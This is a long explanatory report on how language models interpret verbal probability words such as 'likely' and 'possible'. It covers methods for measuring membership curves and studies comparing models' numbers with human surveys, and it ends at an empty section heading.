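The human procedure carries over to a model in five steps:

1. Choose the probabilities. Eleven values from 0% to 100% match the usual slider task, and a few irregular values such as 37% and 63% can be kept for later checks. A text model can't look at a spinner, so describe the chance in several ways, for instance as a percentage or as a bag with 60 red and 40 white balls. A record of past cases also works. Tang and colleagues listed the heights of 20 specimens and asked GPT-4 which word best described the chance that the next one would be below 99. Twelve of the 20 were,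 which suggests about 60% without showing that number.
2. Collect direct ratings. Ask how well "likely" describes a 60% chance, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (perfectly), and use a fresh conversation for each probability. State that ratings in between are welcome. Models can miss middle cases, as *Neither True nor False* (2026) found with statements such as "the patients improved" when only some of them had. People can regard this as neither true nor false, but the models mostly treated it as false.
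3. Collect pair comparisons. Ask which of two chances "likely" describes better, and by how much. Present each pair in both orders and average the results, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. Eleven probabilities make 55 pairs, or 110 prompts. The scores then turn into heights in the same way as a person's arrow positions.
4. Vary the wording and the scenario. Three wordings and four scenarios would be a reasonable minimum. The scenarios should involve claims that the model can't check, such as the number of pets owned by Maria's boss. Belem and colleagues found that models give a higher number for the same word when the claim is true than when it is false, even though the question is about the speaker's opinion.
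5. Repeat each prompt or read the token probabilities. Suppose the model gives the rating "100" a probability of 0.7, "80" a probability of 0.2 and "0" a probability of 0.1. The expected rating is 70 + 16 + 0 = 86, and it takes one query to find. Many providers don't reveal these probabilities, and Belem and colleagues could use them only for OpenAI's models. A model that reasons in writing before it answers needs repeated runs anyway, since its final token probabilities depend on what it has just written.

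With three wordings, four scenarios and ten repeats, pair comparison takes 13,200 queries per word and direct rating takes 1,320. A researcher could rate every word directly, then use pair comparison on a few of them to check whether direct rating makes words look vaguer, as it does with people.

### Checking the curve

The simplest axiom to test is transitivity. If "likely" describes 70% better than 60%, and 60% better than 50%, it should describe 70% better than 50%. Eleven probabilities contain 165 sets of three, and a model that chose at random would break the rule in about 41 of them. The researcher can then use the strength of the preferences to test whether adjacent preferences combine consistently. Splitting the repeated answers into two halves helps because a violation that appears in both halves is probably a stable feature of the model's judgments, while one that appears in only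 one half may be an accident of sampling.

Passing these tests isn't enough, because a model that always picks the larger number never breaks transitivity. It would produce the same rising curve for "likely" and "unlikely", so the test set needs words from both ends of the scale and from the middle. Tang and colleagues found a related problem when they scored whether GPT-4's choice of word shifted consistently as the questions changed. GPT-4 did well partly because it kept choosing the same word, and its scores dropped steeply under a stricter measure that did not count repetition as consistency.

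The more demanding check is whether the curves predict which words the model picks on new items. The researcher describes a new situation with an 80% chance and asks the model to choose a word from a list. Suppose the list contains "plorable" and "likely", and "likely" has the invented curve from the previous section. The best single number is 60% for "plorable" and 70% for "likely", so the single numbers predict "likely", which is closer to 80%. The curves predict "plorable", because its membership at 80% is 1 and that of "likely" is 0.9. If the curves don't predict the model's choices better than the single numbers over many such items, they aren't worth the extra queries.

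As with people, this comparison assumes the heights for the two words are on a common scale. It must also allow for how common each word is, because a model may write "likely" more often than "probable" only because "likely" appeared more often in its training data. The researcher can estimate a fixed bonus for each word from one set of choices and test the predictions on another.

Some models may well fail this check. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the models' explicit ratings didn't match the probabilities with which they produced the sentences. Their choices of the best sentence from a list matched those probabilities somewhat better, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.44 for the two models that resembled people most. This is a reason to prefer comparisons to ratings where the budget allows. If neither predicts the model's choices, the curve describes only how the model rates words.

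### Is a model one subject or many?

A membership function describes how one person understands a word, but a model learned "likely" from text by a vast number of people who understood it in different ways. Its curve could therefore resemble a group curve, with a peak that matches few of those people's own curves. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tests whether a model can represent a population. It compares token probabilities with the share of people who judged that a term covered a given scenario, using about 30 judgments for each of 138 items. Its hypothesis was that the two would correlate poorly. Belem and colleagues found that models' answers vary less than those of a group of people, which makes a model look more like an individual. But a model that always reported the group's most common answer could also produce a narrow range of best guesses.

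One way to test whether the model takes on a different speaker's meaning each time, or acts as a single subject with some random error, is to ask it several questions about "likely" in each of 100 separate conversations. If it takes on different speakers' meanings, its answers will fit together within a conversation and differ between conversations. For example, it will prefer 95% to 70% in the same conversations where it names 90% as the best number. If it acts as a single subject, knowing one answer from a conversation won't help to predict the next.

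The model can see its earlier answers in a conversation and may simply stay consistent with them. The researcher can test this by inserting an answer that the model didn't give. If the inserted answer influences later ones as strongly as the model's own answers do, agreement within conversations is only weak evidence of a hidden population. Until someone runs such a test, it seems safest to treat one version of a model, with fixed settings, as one subject, and to report the spread of its answers separately from the curve.

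### Vagueness, noise and temperature

When a person gives different ratings for the same item, psychologists can treat the variation as part of the vagueness. Norwich and Turksen, whom Rapoport and colleagues quote, thought that the variation contained all the uncertainty about the rating in the person's mind. That view is hard to accept for a language model, because changing the temperature setting can change the variation without changing what the model has learned.

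An average rating of 50 can come from fifty ratings of 0 and fifty of 100, or from a hundred ratings of 50. The hundred ratings of 50 are better evidence that "likely" half fits a probability. A researcher should look at the individual ratings and repeat the task at several temperatures. Partial memberships that remain at temperatures close to zero can't be due to random sampling. Ratings for probabilities that the word plainly doesn't fit, such as 5% for "likely", also help, because any variation there is probably noise.

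Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, shows that extra sampling can add little. The study told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to increase the time a team spends on innovation "slightly", "somewhat", "drastically" and so on, and the model had to choose the new setting. At a temperature of 0, it chose 50% for each of the four weakest words in all 30 runs per word. At 0.7 the answers varied more, but the missing distinctions between words did not appear.

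Temperature can also shift the average answer. When Belem and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's mean answers for claims with a known truth value fell by about 20 points. At 0 the model gives only its most probable number, but at 1 it sometimes gives less probable ones, which may lie mostly on one side of it.

Pair comparisons can avoid this problem if the model answers immediately with a single token and its provider shows the token probabilities. Suppose the odds that the model picks 70% over 60% are 1.5 to 1 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, they become 1.5² = 2.25 to 1, so the logarithm of the odds doubles, as it does for every other pair. If the researcher averages these logarithms to get the heights, the differences between heights also double, and rescaling the curve to run from 0 to 1 cancels the change. The curve is then the same at every temperature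 above zero.

### Wording and reversed scales

Small changes in a prompt can affect the answers more than the word under study does. Wong and colleagues found that some models resembled people when asked about the amount of objects in an image, but for most models the resemblance disappeared when they were asked how to describe the image. In Tabach's experiment, the prompt sometimes included the team's current share of time spent on innovation. That starting figure accounted for about ten times as much of the variation in the answers as the intensity word did. When it was 75%, all ten words led to a typical setting of 80%. Petridis and colleagues used a single template and acknowledge that some of the bias they report may come from its wording.

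One can judge whether this matters for a membership function by comparing how far the peak for "likely" moves when the prompt is reworded with the distance between the peaks for "likely" and "very likely". If rewording moves the peak by 10 points and the two words are only 8 points apart, the measurement can't reliably separate them. Differences between scenarios need more care, since people also read the same word differently in different situations. Each scenario should get its own curve, and the curves should be averaged only if they are similar.

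Models can also read a scale backwards. Petridis and colleagues saw this in early trials, so they explained both ends of the scale in their prompts. Even so, when they asked GPT-5.4 nano to explain its answers, it once gave "impossible" a 90% chance. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, did the wrong task and estimated how likely the text of the prompt was to occur.

If a model reverses the scale in a rating task, its curve will be upside down, with the lowest point where the word fits best. Control items can catch this error. For example, "certain" should get a rating near 100 for a 100% chance and near 0 for a 0% chance. The researcher can also reverse the scale in half of the prompts, so that 0 means a perfect fit, and check that each rating becomes 100 minus its former value. Researchers should report the share of failed controls, because a model that often confuses the ends of the scale on these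 items may do so on the others too.

### Reciting published tables

A model's training text may contain some of the many published tables of probability words, such as Kent's chart, the table by Duan and colleagues, and Sileo and Moens's list of survey medians for 19 expressions. A model that has learned such a table could answer a word-to-number question from memory, and its answer might be unrelated to how the model uses the word.

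If a model's numbers match a survey table, that doesn't prove the model is repeating the table. The tables record what people mean by the words, so a model that learned their meanings from ordinary text would give similar numbers. The useful evidence comes from cases the tables don't cover, such as irregular probabilities. Tabach included starting values such as 53% and 89% so that the model could not rely on memorised defaults. A researcher can also use phrases unlikely to appear in any table, such as "likely, though I wouldn't bet the house on it".

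The shape of the curve is another test. A model that has memorised only "likely = 75%" could still rate other probabilities by their distance from 75%, but its curve would then fall equally fast on both sides, and its curves for other words would be about as wide. Many human curves are lopsided, and the curve for "possible" is much wider than the one for "almost certain". If a model's curves share these features and predict its word choices better than distance from the published number does, memorised single numbers can't be the whole explanation.

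Changing the scenario also helps, because a recited number would stay the same. The weather forecasters who knew an official definition of "chance" still gave it different values in different medical statements. For a model such as OLMo, whose developers publish its training text, researchers can search that text for the tables and compare the listed words with similar unlisted ones.

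## What numbers do models attach to these words, and do people agree?

Most language models rank probability words in the same order as people do, and their numbers are usually within 15 points of the human ones. Where the two differ, the models' numbers tend to be higher. The size of the gap depends partly on which survey of people a researcher uses, because survey results differ somewhat.

### Whose numbers count as human?

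*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990), a common benchmark, tabulates average answers from 20 studies covering 52 expressions. Respondents were mainly students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers. The studies worded their questions differently, but the averages for most expressions varied only modestly ("possible" was an exception). "Certain" averaged 95% and "impossible" 1%. Adding a modifier such as "very" roughly halved the distance to the end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70%, "very likely" should mean about 85%.

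A newer survey, the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* (2019), reached 123 people through social media, most of them undergraduates. Their median for "likely" was 70%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 65% to 75%. About 86% of all answers ended in 0 or 5, so a 5-point difference between two medians is often a single step on the scale people use.

According to Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, the largest open dataset of this kind used to cover just over a hundred people. Kucharski's own online quiz drew more than 5,000. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, analysed the numbers that 5,174 of them gave for 19 phrases, including these (all in %):

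| Phrase | Mean | Median | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly unlikely | 9.2 | 5 | 1 to 20 |
| Improbable | 13.4 | 10 | 1 to 30 |
| Unlikely | 19.0 | 20 | 5 to 30 |
| About even | 50.0 | 50 | 50 to 50 |
| Realistic possibility | 57.0 | 60 | 25 to 80 |
| Probable | 71.4 | 75 | 60 to 85 |
| Likely | 72.6 | 75 | 60 to 85 |
| Highly likely | 85.3 | 90 | 75 to 95 |
| Almost certain | 94.0 | 95 | 90 to 99 |

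Near the ends of the scale, the mean tends to be closer to 50% than the median is, because stray answers can fall further from the median on that side. Some of these answers are probably mistakes. Kucharski, in *CAPphrase*, gives the example of someone misreading "highly unlikely" as "highly likely", and removes any answer more than four standard deviations from the phrase's mean. Thimons kept every answer. The participants were volunteers, mostly from Britain and the United States and highly educated, so even this large sample doesn't represent the public.

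The median for "likely" is 75% in the quiz and 70% in the Illinois survey. In the pooled table by Duan and colleagues, which combines direct estimates with ranges and converted rating-scale answers, the value is 65.5%. A model that answers "75%" matches the quiz median but is 9.5 points above the pooled value.

### Nineteen models against the older averages

Petridis and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, in August 2026. They gave 19 models eleven words, from "impossible" to "certain", and compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages. The models ranged from small open ones, such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model for a single whole number from 0 to 100, ten times per word, which gave 2,090 answers.

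On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people did. They agreed almost perfectly with each other on three anchor words, "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", and their values for these were close to the human ones. They gave most of the other words higher numbers than people did.

The researchers also looked at pairs of opposites. They added the average numbers for the two words and subtracted 100, so "unlikely" at 20% and "likely" at 80% would give zero. The last column below is the models' result minus the people's, which is how far the models' numbers for the two words together exceed the human ones:

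| Pair | Models | Standard deviation across models | People | Models minus people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| impossible / certain | −0.07 | 1.24 | −2 | 1.9 |
| very unlikely / very likely | −4.26 | 2.89 | −7 | 2.7 |
| improbable / probable | −8.75 | 6.91 | −16 | 7.3 |
| unlikely / likely | −4.29 | 5.37 | −15 | 10.7 |

(Mosteller and Youtz's averages of 1% and 95% would give people −4 for the first pair.)

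The human sums fall short of 100 because people place positive words closer to 50% than their negative counterparts, as Reagan and colleagues found. For example, 70% for "likely" and 15% for "unlikely" add up to 85, which is 15 short. The models' sums are closer to 100, but this may not mean that they treat opposites more logically, because their numbers are higher overall and raising both words by a few points also raises the sum. For "likely" and "unlikely", the models' numbers average about 5 points higher per word than people's.

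Part of that excess depends on which people the models are compared with. In Kucharski's data, the means for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 91.6, which is 8.4 short of 100 instead of 15 short. Compared with those people, the models' excess for the pair drops from 10.7 points to about 4. For "probable" and "improbable", it only falls from 7.3 to 6.5 points. Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that people's use of the words may have shifted since the older studies. The change could also come from differences between the two groups of people and between the questions they answered.

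Petridis and colleagues found that models gave significantly higher numbers than people did for both negative and positive words. Their abstract stresses that models overrate negative expressions such as "unlikely" and "improbable". The excess was larger for negative words by 2.1 points on average, but the median difference was only 0.9 points, and the two tests of the difference were borderline (p = 0.05 and p = 0.067). The difference wasn't significant when the models also had to explain their answers. The researchers call the asymmetry "suggestive rather than established".

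Asking for an explanation made most models' answers less variable, but it didn't remove the upward shift. It also narrowed the difference between negative and positive words in 13 of the 19 models. The evidence for this narrowing is stronger (p = 0.006) because it compares each model with itself. Qwen 14B and Llama 3 8B, whose answers were already furthest from people's, moved further away on "probable" when asked for an explanation.

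A shift of 5 points could matter in practice. Suppose a model assigns 20% to "unlikely" and a patient takes the word to mean 15%. If the model writes that side effects are unlikely, the patient will be slightly too reassured. If it writes that recovery is unlikely, the patient will be slightly too pessimistic. This assumes the model writes "unlikely" when its own estimate is around 20%, which a word-to-number task can't show.

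### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against 123 people

In a 2024 preprint, Tang and colleagues compared earlier models with the 123 people in the Illinois survey, using the same 17 words. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of the words and GPT-4 on 12. The study later appeared in the journal *npj Complexity*, according to the USC Information Sciences Institute's *When Probably Isn't Enough*.

The researchers collected 15 answers per word from each model by placing the word in short English contexts. They then used the Mann–Whitney test, which pairs every human answer with every model answer and counts how often the human's number is higher, with ties counting as half. With 123 people and 15 model answers, there are 1,845 pairs. If people and model gave similar numbers, the human's would be higher in about half of them. The preprint gives these results for GPT-4, and the last column turns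 its counts into shares:

| Word | People's median | Gap between medians | Pairs in which the human's number is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| likely | 70% | 15 points | 22% |
| probable | 70% | 10 points | 23% |
| unlikely | 20% | 10 points | 25% |
| we doubt | 20% | 10 points | 27% |
| little chance | 10% | 10 points | 33% |
| highly likely | 90% | 0 points | 42% |
| almost certain | 95% | 0 points | 52% |
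| about even | 50% | 0 points | 52% |

The first five differences are statistically significant and the last three are not. The preprint gives the size of the gaps but not their direction, though the low shares in the first five rows imply that GPT-4's numbers were higher. Its median for "likely" would then be 85%. This fits the later result from Petridis and colleagues, including the agreement on words near the middle and top of the scale.

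On "probable", GPT-3.5 was 5 points away from people, half the gap of GPT-4, the stronger model. GPT-3.5 was generally closer to the human answers in other contexts too. Two small Llama 2 models often differed from people by more than either GPT model.

Kejriwal, one of the researchers, also reports that changing "he" to "she" in a prompt often made the models' estimates more rigid. In the preprint, the models' answers varied less than people's with either pronoun, but gender made no significant difference to a given model's numbers. Both statements could be true, because answers can become less spread out without becoming higher or lower overall.

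### Agreement with a crowd

Belem and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2024. They used their 60 sentences about claims that nobody could check, such as the one about the pets of Maria's boss, so that knowledge of the facts couldn't affect the answers. The 94 participants, all in the United States, answered in steps of 5%. Each person saw each of 14 expressions twice, giving 188 human answers per expression. Ten models then answered similar questions.

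The researchers scored each answer by the share of human answers that matched it exactly. Suppose 100 people read "likely" (the figures are invented):

| Answer | 60% | 65% | 70% | 75% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10 | 15 | 30 | 25 | 20 |

A model that always answers 70% scores 30, the highest possible score for this word. The people themselves score less on average, because most of them gave a less common answer. Ten people score 10, fifteen score 15, and so on, which averages 22.5. In general, if P(k) is the share of people who give the answer k:

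average person's score = sum of P(k)² ≤ largest P(k)

The two sides are equal only if every answer that people give is equally common. Otherwise, always giving the commonest answer beats the average person. These are the real scores, averaged over the 14 expressions. The last column gives the distance between a respondent's mean answer and the crowd's mean, also averaged over the expressions:

| Respondent | Agreement score | Average error |
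|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest human answer | 27.6 | not given |
| Gemini | 25.4 | 4.1 points |
| GPT-4 | 24.4 | 4.6 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 23.6 | 5.6 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 21.8 | 5.9 points |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 21.8 | 7.2 points |
| ChatGPT | 19.7 | 6.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 18.9 | 5.6 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.8 | 12.0 points |
| Average individual | 17.6 | 8.9 points |
| OLMo 7B | 11.1 | 21.4 points |
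| Gemma 2B | 8.1 | 20.2 points |

The first seven models in the table did significantly better than the average individual, but that doesn't mean they understand the words better than people do. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60% isn't wrong, but gets a worse score because most people give a different number. A model can score well by giving the typical answer every time, and most of the models' answers were bunched around a few numbers. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 generally made answers more varied, but not for GPT-4.

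Near misses also score poorly. In the invented crowd, a model that always answers 80% scores 20, less than the average person, even though its answer is 10 percentage points from the most common one. This may explain why GPT-4o scored much lower than Llama 3 70B even though their average errors were almost identical. The average error is a better guide to how far a reader might be misled, but it is a little unfair to individual people because each person's mean for an expression comes from only two answers.

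An earlier experiment with GPT-4 gave a similar result. *Use of probabilistic phrases in a coordination game* (Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues, 2023) treated communication as a game in which one player turns a probability into a phrase and the other tries to recover the number. GPT-4 and human participants played the second player for 23 phrases, such as "small chance" and "most likely". Twenty-five people saw the phrases in investment advice and another 25 saw them in medical advice.

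To measure disagreement, the researchers treated each participant's 23 numbers as a point and added up its distances from everyone else's points. GPT-4's total was lower than the median participant's in both contexts. Here too, the measure favours a respondent whose numbers are near the middle of the group's.

The same data also revealed a consistent difference. After setting aside one phrase per context on which GPT-4 was far off, the researchers fitted a straight line to predict people's median answers from GPT-4's:

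- investment advice: people's median = 1.6 + 0.83 × GPT-4's number
- medical advice: people's median = 11.4 + 0.83 × GPT-4's number

When GPT-4 gave 90%, the lines predict that people would give 77% in the investment context and 86% in the medical one. When it gave 10%, they predict 10% and 20%. GPT-4's high numbers were therefore above people's in both contexts, as in the other studies, but its low numbers were below people's in the medical one. This suggests that the models' tendency to give higher numbers than people do for negative words may not hold in every setting, but the evidence is weak because the researchers used only GPT-4's first answer to each question.

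### Why the verdicts differ

GPT-4 differed from people on 12 of 17 words in one study and agreed with the crowd better than the average person did in another. These results are compatible because an average error of 4.6 points can include a gap of 15 points on "likely" if the gaps on many other words are close to zero, as they were for "almost certain" and "about even".

The number of words with a significant difference is also a poor guide to how large the differences are. A significance test checks whether chance could easily produce a gap, so a larger sample can make even a small gap significant. The test also treats a model's 15 answers as 15 independent subjects. If GPT-4 gives the same number in all 15 contexts, the result looks very certain, but the repeats show only that this one model answers consistently. The ten repeats in the study by Petridis and colleagues have the same limitation,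 and the study's tests across models have a sample of 19.

A model can match people's median answer and still differ from their mean. A model that answers 90% for "highly likely" matches the median in Kucharski's quiz but is 4.7 points above the mean. One that answers 5% for "highly unlikely" also matches the median but is 4.2 points below the mean. So a model that gives typical human answers will tend to look too extreme when compared with human means. This could account for some of the excess that Petridis and colleagues found for positive words, but it can't explain why the models' numbers for "unlikely" and "improbable" were also above the human averages.

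The questions differed too. Petridis and colleagues presented a word on its own, Tang and colleagues put it in a short context, and Belem and colleagues asked what a named speaker believed. No study has tested the same current models on all three versions and compared them with one group of people, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement comes from the wording.

The newest models in these comparisons are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and a brief search in late 2026 found no word-to-number results for later ones. Later models will probably rank the words in the same order as people do, since nearly every model that Petridis and colleagues tested did, regardless of size. There's less reason to expect the upward shift to disappear as models improve. Petridis and colleagues found that larger models didn't reliably correct it, and GPT-4's numbers were further from people's than GPT-3.5's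 were.

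## Why is "possible" harder to pin down than "likely"?

Petridis and colleagues tested eleven words, and models and people differed most on "possible." The 19 models gave it an average probability of about 51%, compared with about 37% in the older surveys of people. Estimates also varied more between models for "possible" than for any other word.

"Possible" is harder to pin down because it has two readings. Literally, it means only that the chance isn't zero, so it applies to a 95% chance as well as a 5% chance. In conversation, it usually suggests a low or moderate chance, because a speaker who thought the chance was high would have said "likely".

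### The literal reading

In *Epistemic Modals*, Yalcin (2007) treats a claim that something might be so as a condition on a body of information, which must leave open at least one case in which the thing is true. Suppose the records rule out every opening year for the railway bridge except 1932 and 1934. Then "It is possible that the bridge opened in 1934" is correct, however strongly the evidence favours 1932.

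"Likely" says more than this. In *Gradable epistemic modals, probability, and scale structure*, the linguist Daniel Lassiter puts "possible", "probable", "likely" and "certain" on a single scale of probability from 0 to 1. Klecha, in *Positive and Conditional Semantics for Gradable Modals*, states Lassiter's definitions of three of them:

- "possible": the probability is above 0;
- "likely": the probability reaches a standard that depends on the context;
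- "certain": the probability is 1.

The probability an outcome needs to count as "likely" can change. *Talking about probability* (2015) cites experiments in which people's acceptance of the word depended on how many other outcomes they had in mind. A runner with a 40% chance might count as likely to win against nine rivals but not against one. Even when the curve for "likely" shifts along the scale, the word still separates higher chances from lower ones, whereas "possible", taken literally, only separates zero from everything else.

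Klecha disputes part of Lassiter's account and argues that "possible" doesn't come in degrees. Klecha searched a large collection of texts and found that 18% of the uses of "likely" were comparatives, such as "more likely", against 0.18% of the uses of "possible". Lassiter replies in a later chapter, *Certainty and possibility*, that people do write "very possible" and "too possible", and that they talk about increasing a possibility. The dispute matters less for measurement than it seems to, because on both accounts the plain word "possible" applies to any chance above zero.

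One piece of survey evidence also points to the literal reading. The halving rule that Mosteller and Youtz found for "very" also covers prefixes such as "un-" and "im-", which move a word to the other end of the scale. If "likely" is 30 points from the top, "unlikely" should be about 15 points from the bottom. With "possible" at 37%, the rule would put "impossible" above 30%, but people put it at 1%. That makes sense if "impossible" denies the literal claim that the chance is above zero.

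### The conversational reading

People who hear that something is possible usually infer more than that it isn't ruled out. Rudin's *Deriving a Variable-Strength Might* starts from the sentence "Paul might come to the party". A host who hears it may buy more snacks, which would be odd if the sentence meant only that Paul's coming isn't ruled out.

Rudin's explanation is that tiny chances seldom matter, so a cooperative speaker wouldn't mention one. How large a chance must be to be worth mentioning depends on the question. If people care only about rough thirds of the probability scale, a chance below 33% counts as zero, and "might" suggests at least 33%. If they care about steps of 10 percentage points, "might" suggests at least 10%. Rudin argues that other expressions of possibility work the same way.

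This lower limit is an inference and not part of the literal meaning, because a speaker can cancel it. Someone can answer "Yeah, he might, but it's extremely unlikely" without contradiction. It sounds much stranger to agree that it isn't impossible that Paul will come but insist that it's wrong to say he might. Some cases are awkward for this account, though. Rudin quotes a writer who says it is "just not true" that a bat might get tangled in your hair, presumably meaning that the chance is too small to worry about.

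The upper limit on the chance that "possible" conveys comes from the words the speaker didn't choose. In mathematical models of this reasoning, the listener works out which chances would have led a sensible speaker to pick the word. In *Complex probability expressions & higher-order uncertainty*, Herbstritt and Franke compare one such model with data on how people use and interpret "possible" and "likely".

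In an invented example, the chance of rain is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and the listener starts out thinking these equally probable. The speaker can say "possible", which is true of all five, or "likely", which is true only of 70% and 90%.

1. A listener who takes the words literally gives each of the five chances a weight of 0.2 after "possible", and gives 70% and 90% a weight of 0.5 each after "likely".
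2. A speaker who knows that the chance is 70% chooses between the words in proportion to these weights. They say "possible" 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5) = 29% of the time, and the same holds at 90%. At 10%, 30% or 50% they always say "possible", because "likely" would be false.
3. A listener who expects this and hears "possible" gives 10%, 30% and 50% a weight of 0.28 each, and 70% and 90% a weight of 0.08 each. The average chance is 38%.

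If the speaker could also have said "unlikely" for 10% and 30%, a listener who hears "possible" favors the middle of the range instead. The listener now gives 50% a weight of 0.47 and each of the other chances 0.13, so the average rises to 50%. The conversational meaning of "possible" therefore depends on which other words the listener thinks were available. The two results resemble the real averages for people and models, but this means little because the figures are invented and different ones would give different results.

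### What people answer

Mosteller and Youtz report that "possible" had "distinctly different meanings for different people". According to Petridis and colleagues, some answers clustered near zero and others near 50%. The average would be 37% if, for example, about 71% of people answered 50% and the rest answered 5%.

The evidence that later surveys found the same split is weaker than it looks. Petridis and colleagues cite *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) as support, but "possible" wasn't among the seven phrases in that survey, which ran from "almost no chance" to "almost certainly". A better check would go back to the original answers, and Mosteller and Youtz archived those of the science writers they surveyed in *Numerical Meanings of Probabilistic Expressions* (2006).

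Kucharski's quiz didn't include plain "possible" either, but it had several close relatives. Thimons gives these figures (all in %, except that the standard deviations are in points):

| Phrase | Mean | Standard deviation | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could happen | 39.7 | 18.2 | 15 to 60 |
| Might happen | 40.0 | 17.7 | 15 to 60 |
| May happen | 41.9 | 17.0 | 20 to 60 |
| Realistic possibility | 57.0 | 20.5 | 25 to 80 |
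| Likely | 72.6 | 10.3 | 60 to 85 |

People disagreed far more about the four possibility phrases than about "likely". The phrases lie near the middle of the scale, where answers can stray in both directions, but that doesn't fully explain the disagreement. "About even" lies there too, and its standard deviation was only 3.7 points. An official definition doesn't seem to produce agreement. British intelligence reports use "realistic possibility" to mean a chance of 40% to 50%, as Kucharski notes, but the quiz answers averaged 57% and varied more than those for any other phrase.

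The table also gives little sign of a large group of answers near zero. At most a tenth of the participants gave "could happen" or "might happen" a probability below 15%. Either "possible" differs from these phrases in this way, or the older surveys found a split because of how they asked the question.

Another experiment suggests how near-zero answers could arise. *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain* (Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon, 2013) examines which outcomes people link to a word, instead of asking for its probability. When outcomes follow a bell-shaped distribution, people tend to use "certain" for the lowest values and "possible" for the highest. For example, if most phone batteries of some type last about ten hours and a very few last fifteen, people would say that it is possible for the battery to last fifteen hours. Someone who takes "possible" to mean the highest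 value that could occur has good reason to answer with a number near zero.

People disagree about what "possible" means, and the spinner experiments showed that the word is very vague even to a single person. One person's curve most often had a single peak, as the conversational reading would predict.

### Two curves behind one average

The two readings give very different membership functions. In this invented pair, the literal curve jumps to 1 as soon as the chance is above zero and stays there, while the conversational one peaks at 20%:

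| Probability | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal "possible" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conversational "possible" | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

On the literal curve, every probability from 10% to 100% ties for the peak, so we can take the mean of those values, 55%, as the literal answer. The conversational curve peaks at 20%. If half of a group gives the first answer and half gives the second, the group's average is 37.5%. That is almost exactly the real human average, but it doesn't describe how anyone in the group uses "possible". For the literal half, 40% fits perfectly, but so do 10% and 90%. For the conversational half, 40% fits only half as well as 20% does, and 50% hardly fits.

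You also can't tell from the average which mixture of answers produced it. The group with 71% of its answers at 50% and the rest at 5% has a mean of about 37%, and so would a group in which everyone took "possible" to mean 37%.

### What the models' 51% could mean

The models' average for "possible" is close to their average for "even chance". A curve for "even chance" should be a narrow spike at 50%, while the literal curve for "possible" is flat, but both are centered near 50%. The similar averages therefore don't show that the models treat the two terms as synonyms.

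The wording of the question makes it quite plausible that models read "possible" literally, as "not zero". Petridis and colleagues asked for the probability that "the event described by the word" will happen, and told the models that 50 stands for a coin flip. They presented the word without a particular claim, so beliefs about a claim, which can also shift a model's number, had no effect. The literal reading gives no basis for choosing one number over another, and 50 is the obvious answer. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes answered 50% even for "impossible", citing the lack of context. The 14-point gap between models and people may therefore reflect how each responds to an underspecified question as much as what each means by the word.

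Asking models to explain their answers usually made the answers more consistent, but it made several strong models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, much less consistent on "possible". The same models varied little on almost every other word. Petridis and colleagues suggest that a model that has to justify its number may interpret "possible" differently from one run to the next. Explanations also appeared to move Qwen 14B's and Llama 3 8B's answers for both "possible" and "probable" further from people's.

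A second reading of "possible" could reasonably explain the variable answers, but the data can't confirm it. A flat curve, where 20%, 50% and 80% all fit equally well, would also produce variable answers, because small differences in the reasoning could lead to any of them. Telling the two explanations apart requires checking whether the answers form two peaks. Petridis and colleagues say they didn't test for this because they had too few answers per model.

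Ten answers are too few to detect two readings reliably. Even if a model took each reading half the time, about one in nine sets of ten answers would contain two or fewer from one of the readings. Two readings also don't always produce two visible peaks. A mixture of two equally common, equally wide bell curves has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. If the readings were centred on 20% and 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, both peaks would be visible in a large sample. With a standard deviation of 15 points or more, they would merge into one.

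### Telling the readings apart

More answers to the same question would help, but it is easier to ask about chances where the readings disagree, especially high ones:

| Question to the model | Literal reading | Conversational reading |
|---|---|---|
| Does "possible" describe a 90% chance? | Yes | No, or poorly |
| Does it describe 20% better than 90%? | No, both equally well | Yes |
| What is the highest chance it could stand for? | 100% | Perhaps 50% |
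| Does its fit at 80% change if "likely" is also on offer? | No | Yes, it falls |

The most direct way to test the reasoning about alternatives is to change which other words are available. A researcher could first have the model rate how well "possible" describes an 80% chance when the only other words in the list are "impossible" and "certain", and then add "likely" and "unlikely". If the rating drops, the model's interpretation of "possible" depends on what else the speaker could have said.

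Rudin's cancellation test also works on models. A researcher can ask a model whether "It's possible, but extremely unlikely" contradicts itself, and then ask the same about "It's possible, and in fact almost certain". If the model accepts both sentences, it treats the lower and upper limits of "possible" as inferences that a speaker can withdraw. If it rejects the second, it treats the upper limit as part of the word's meaning.

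A model can also have both readings, as people do. Researchers should therefore ask it separately whether it is true that an event with a 90% chance is possible, and whether "possible" is a good word for that chance. A competent English speaker would probably answer yes to the first and no to the second. If a model does the same, it has both readings, and a single curve for "possible" would mix them.

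## How do a model's words differ from those of an individual user?

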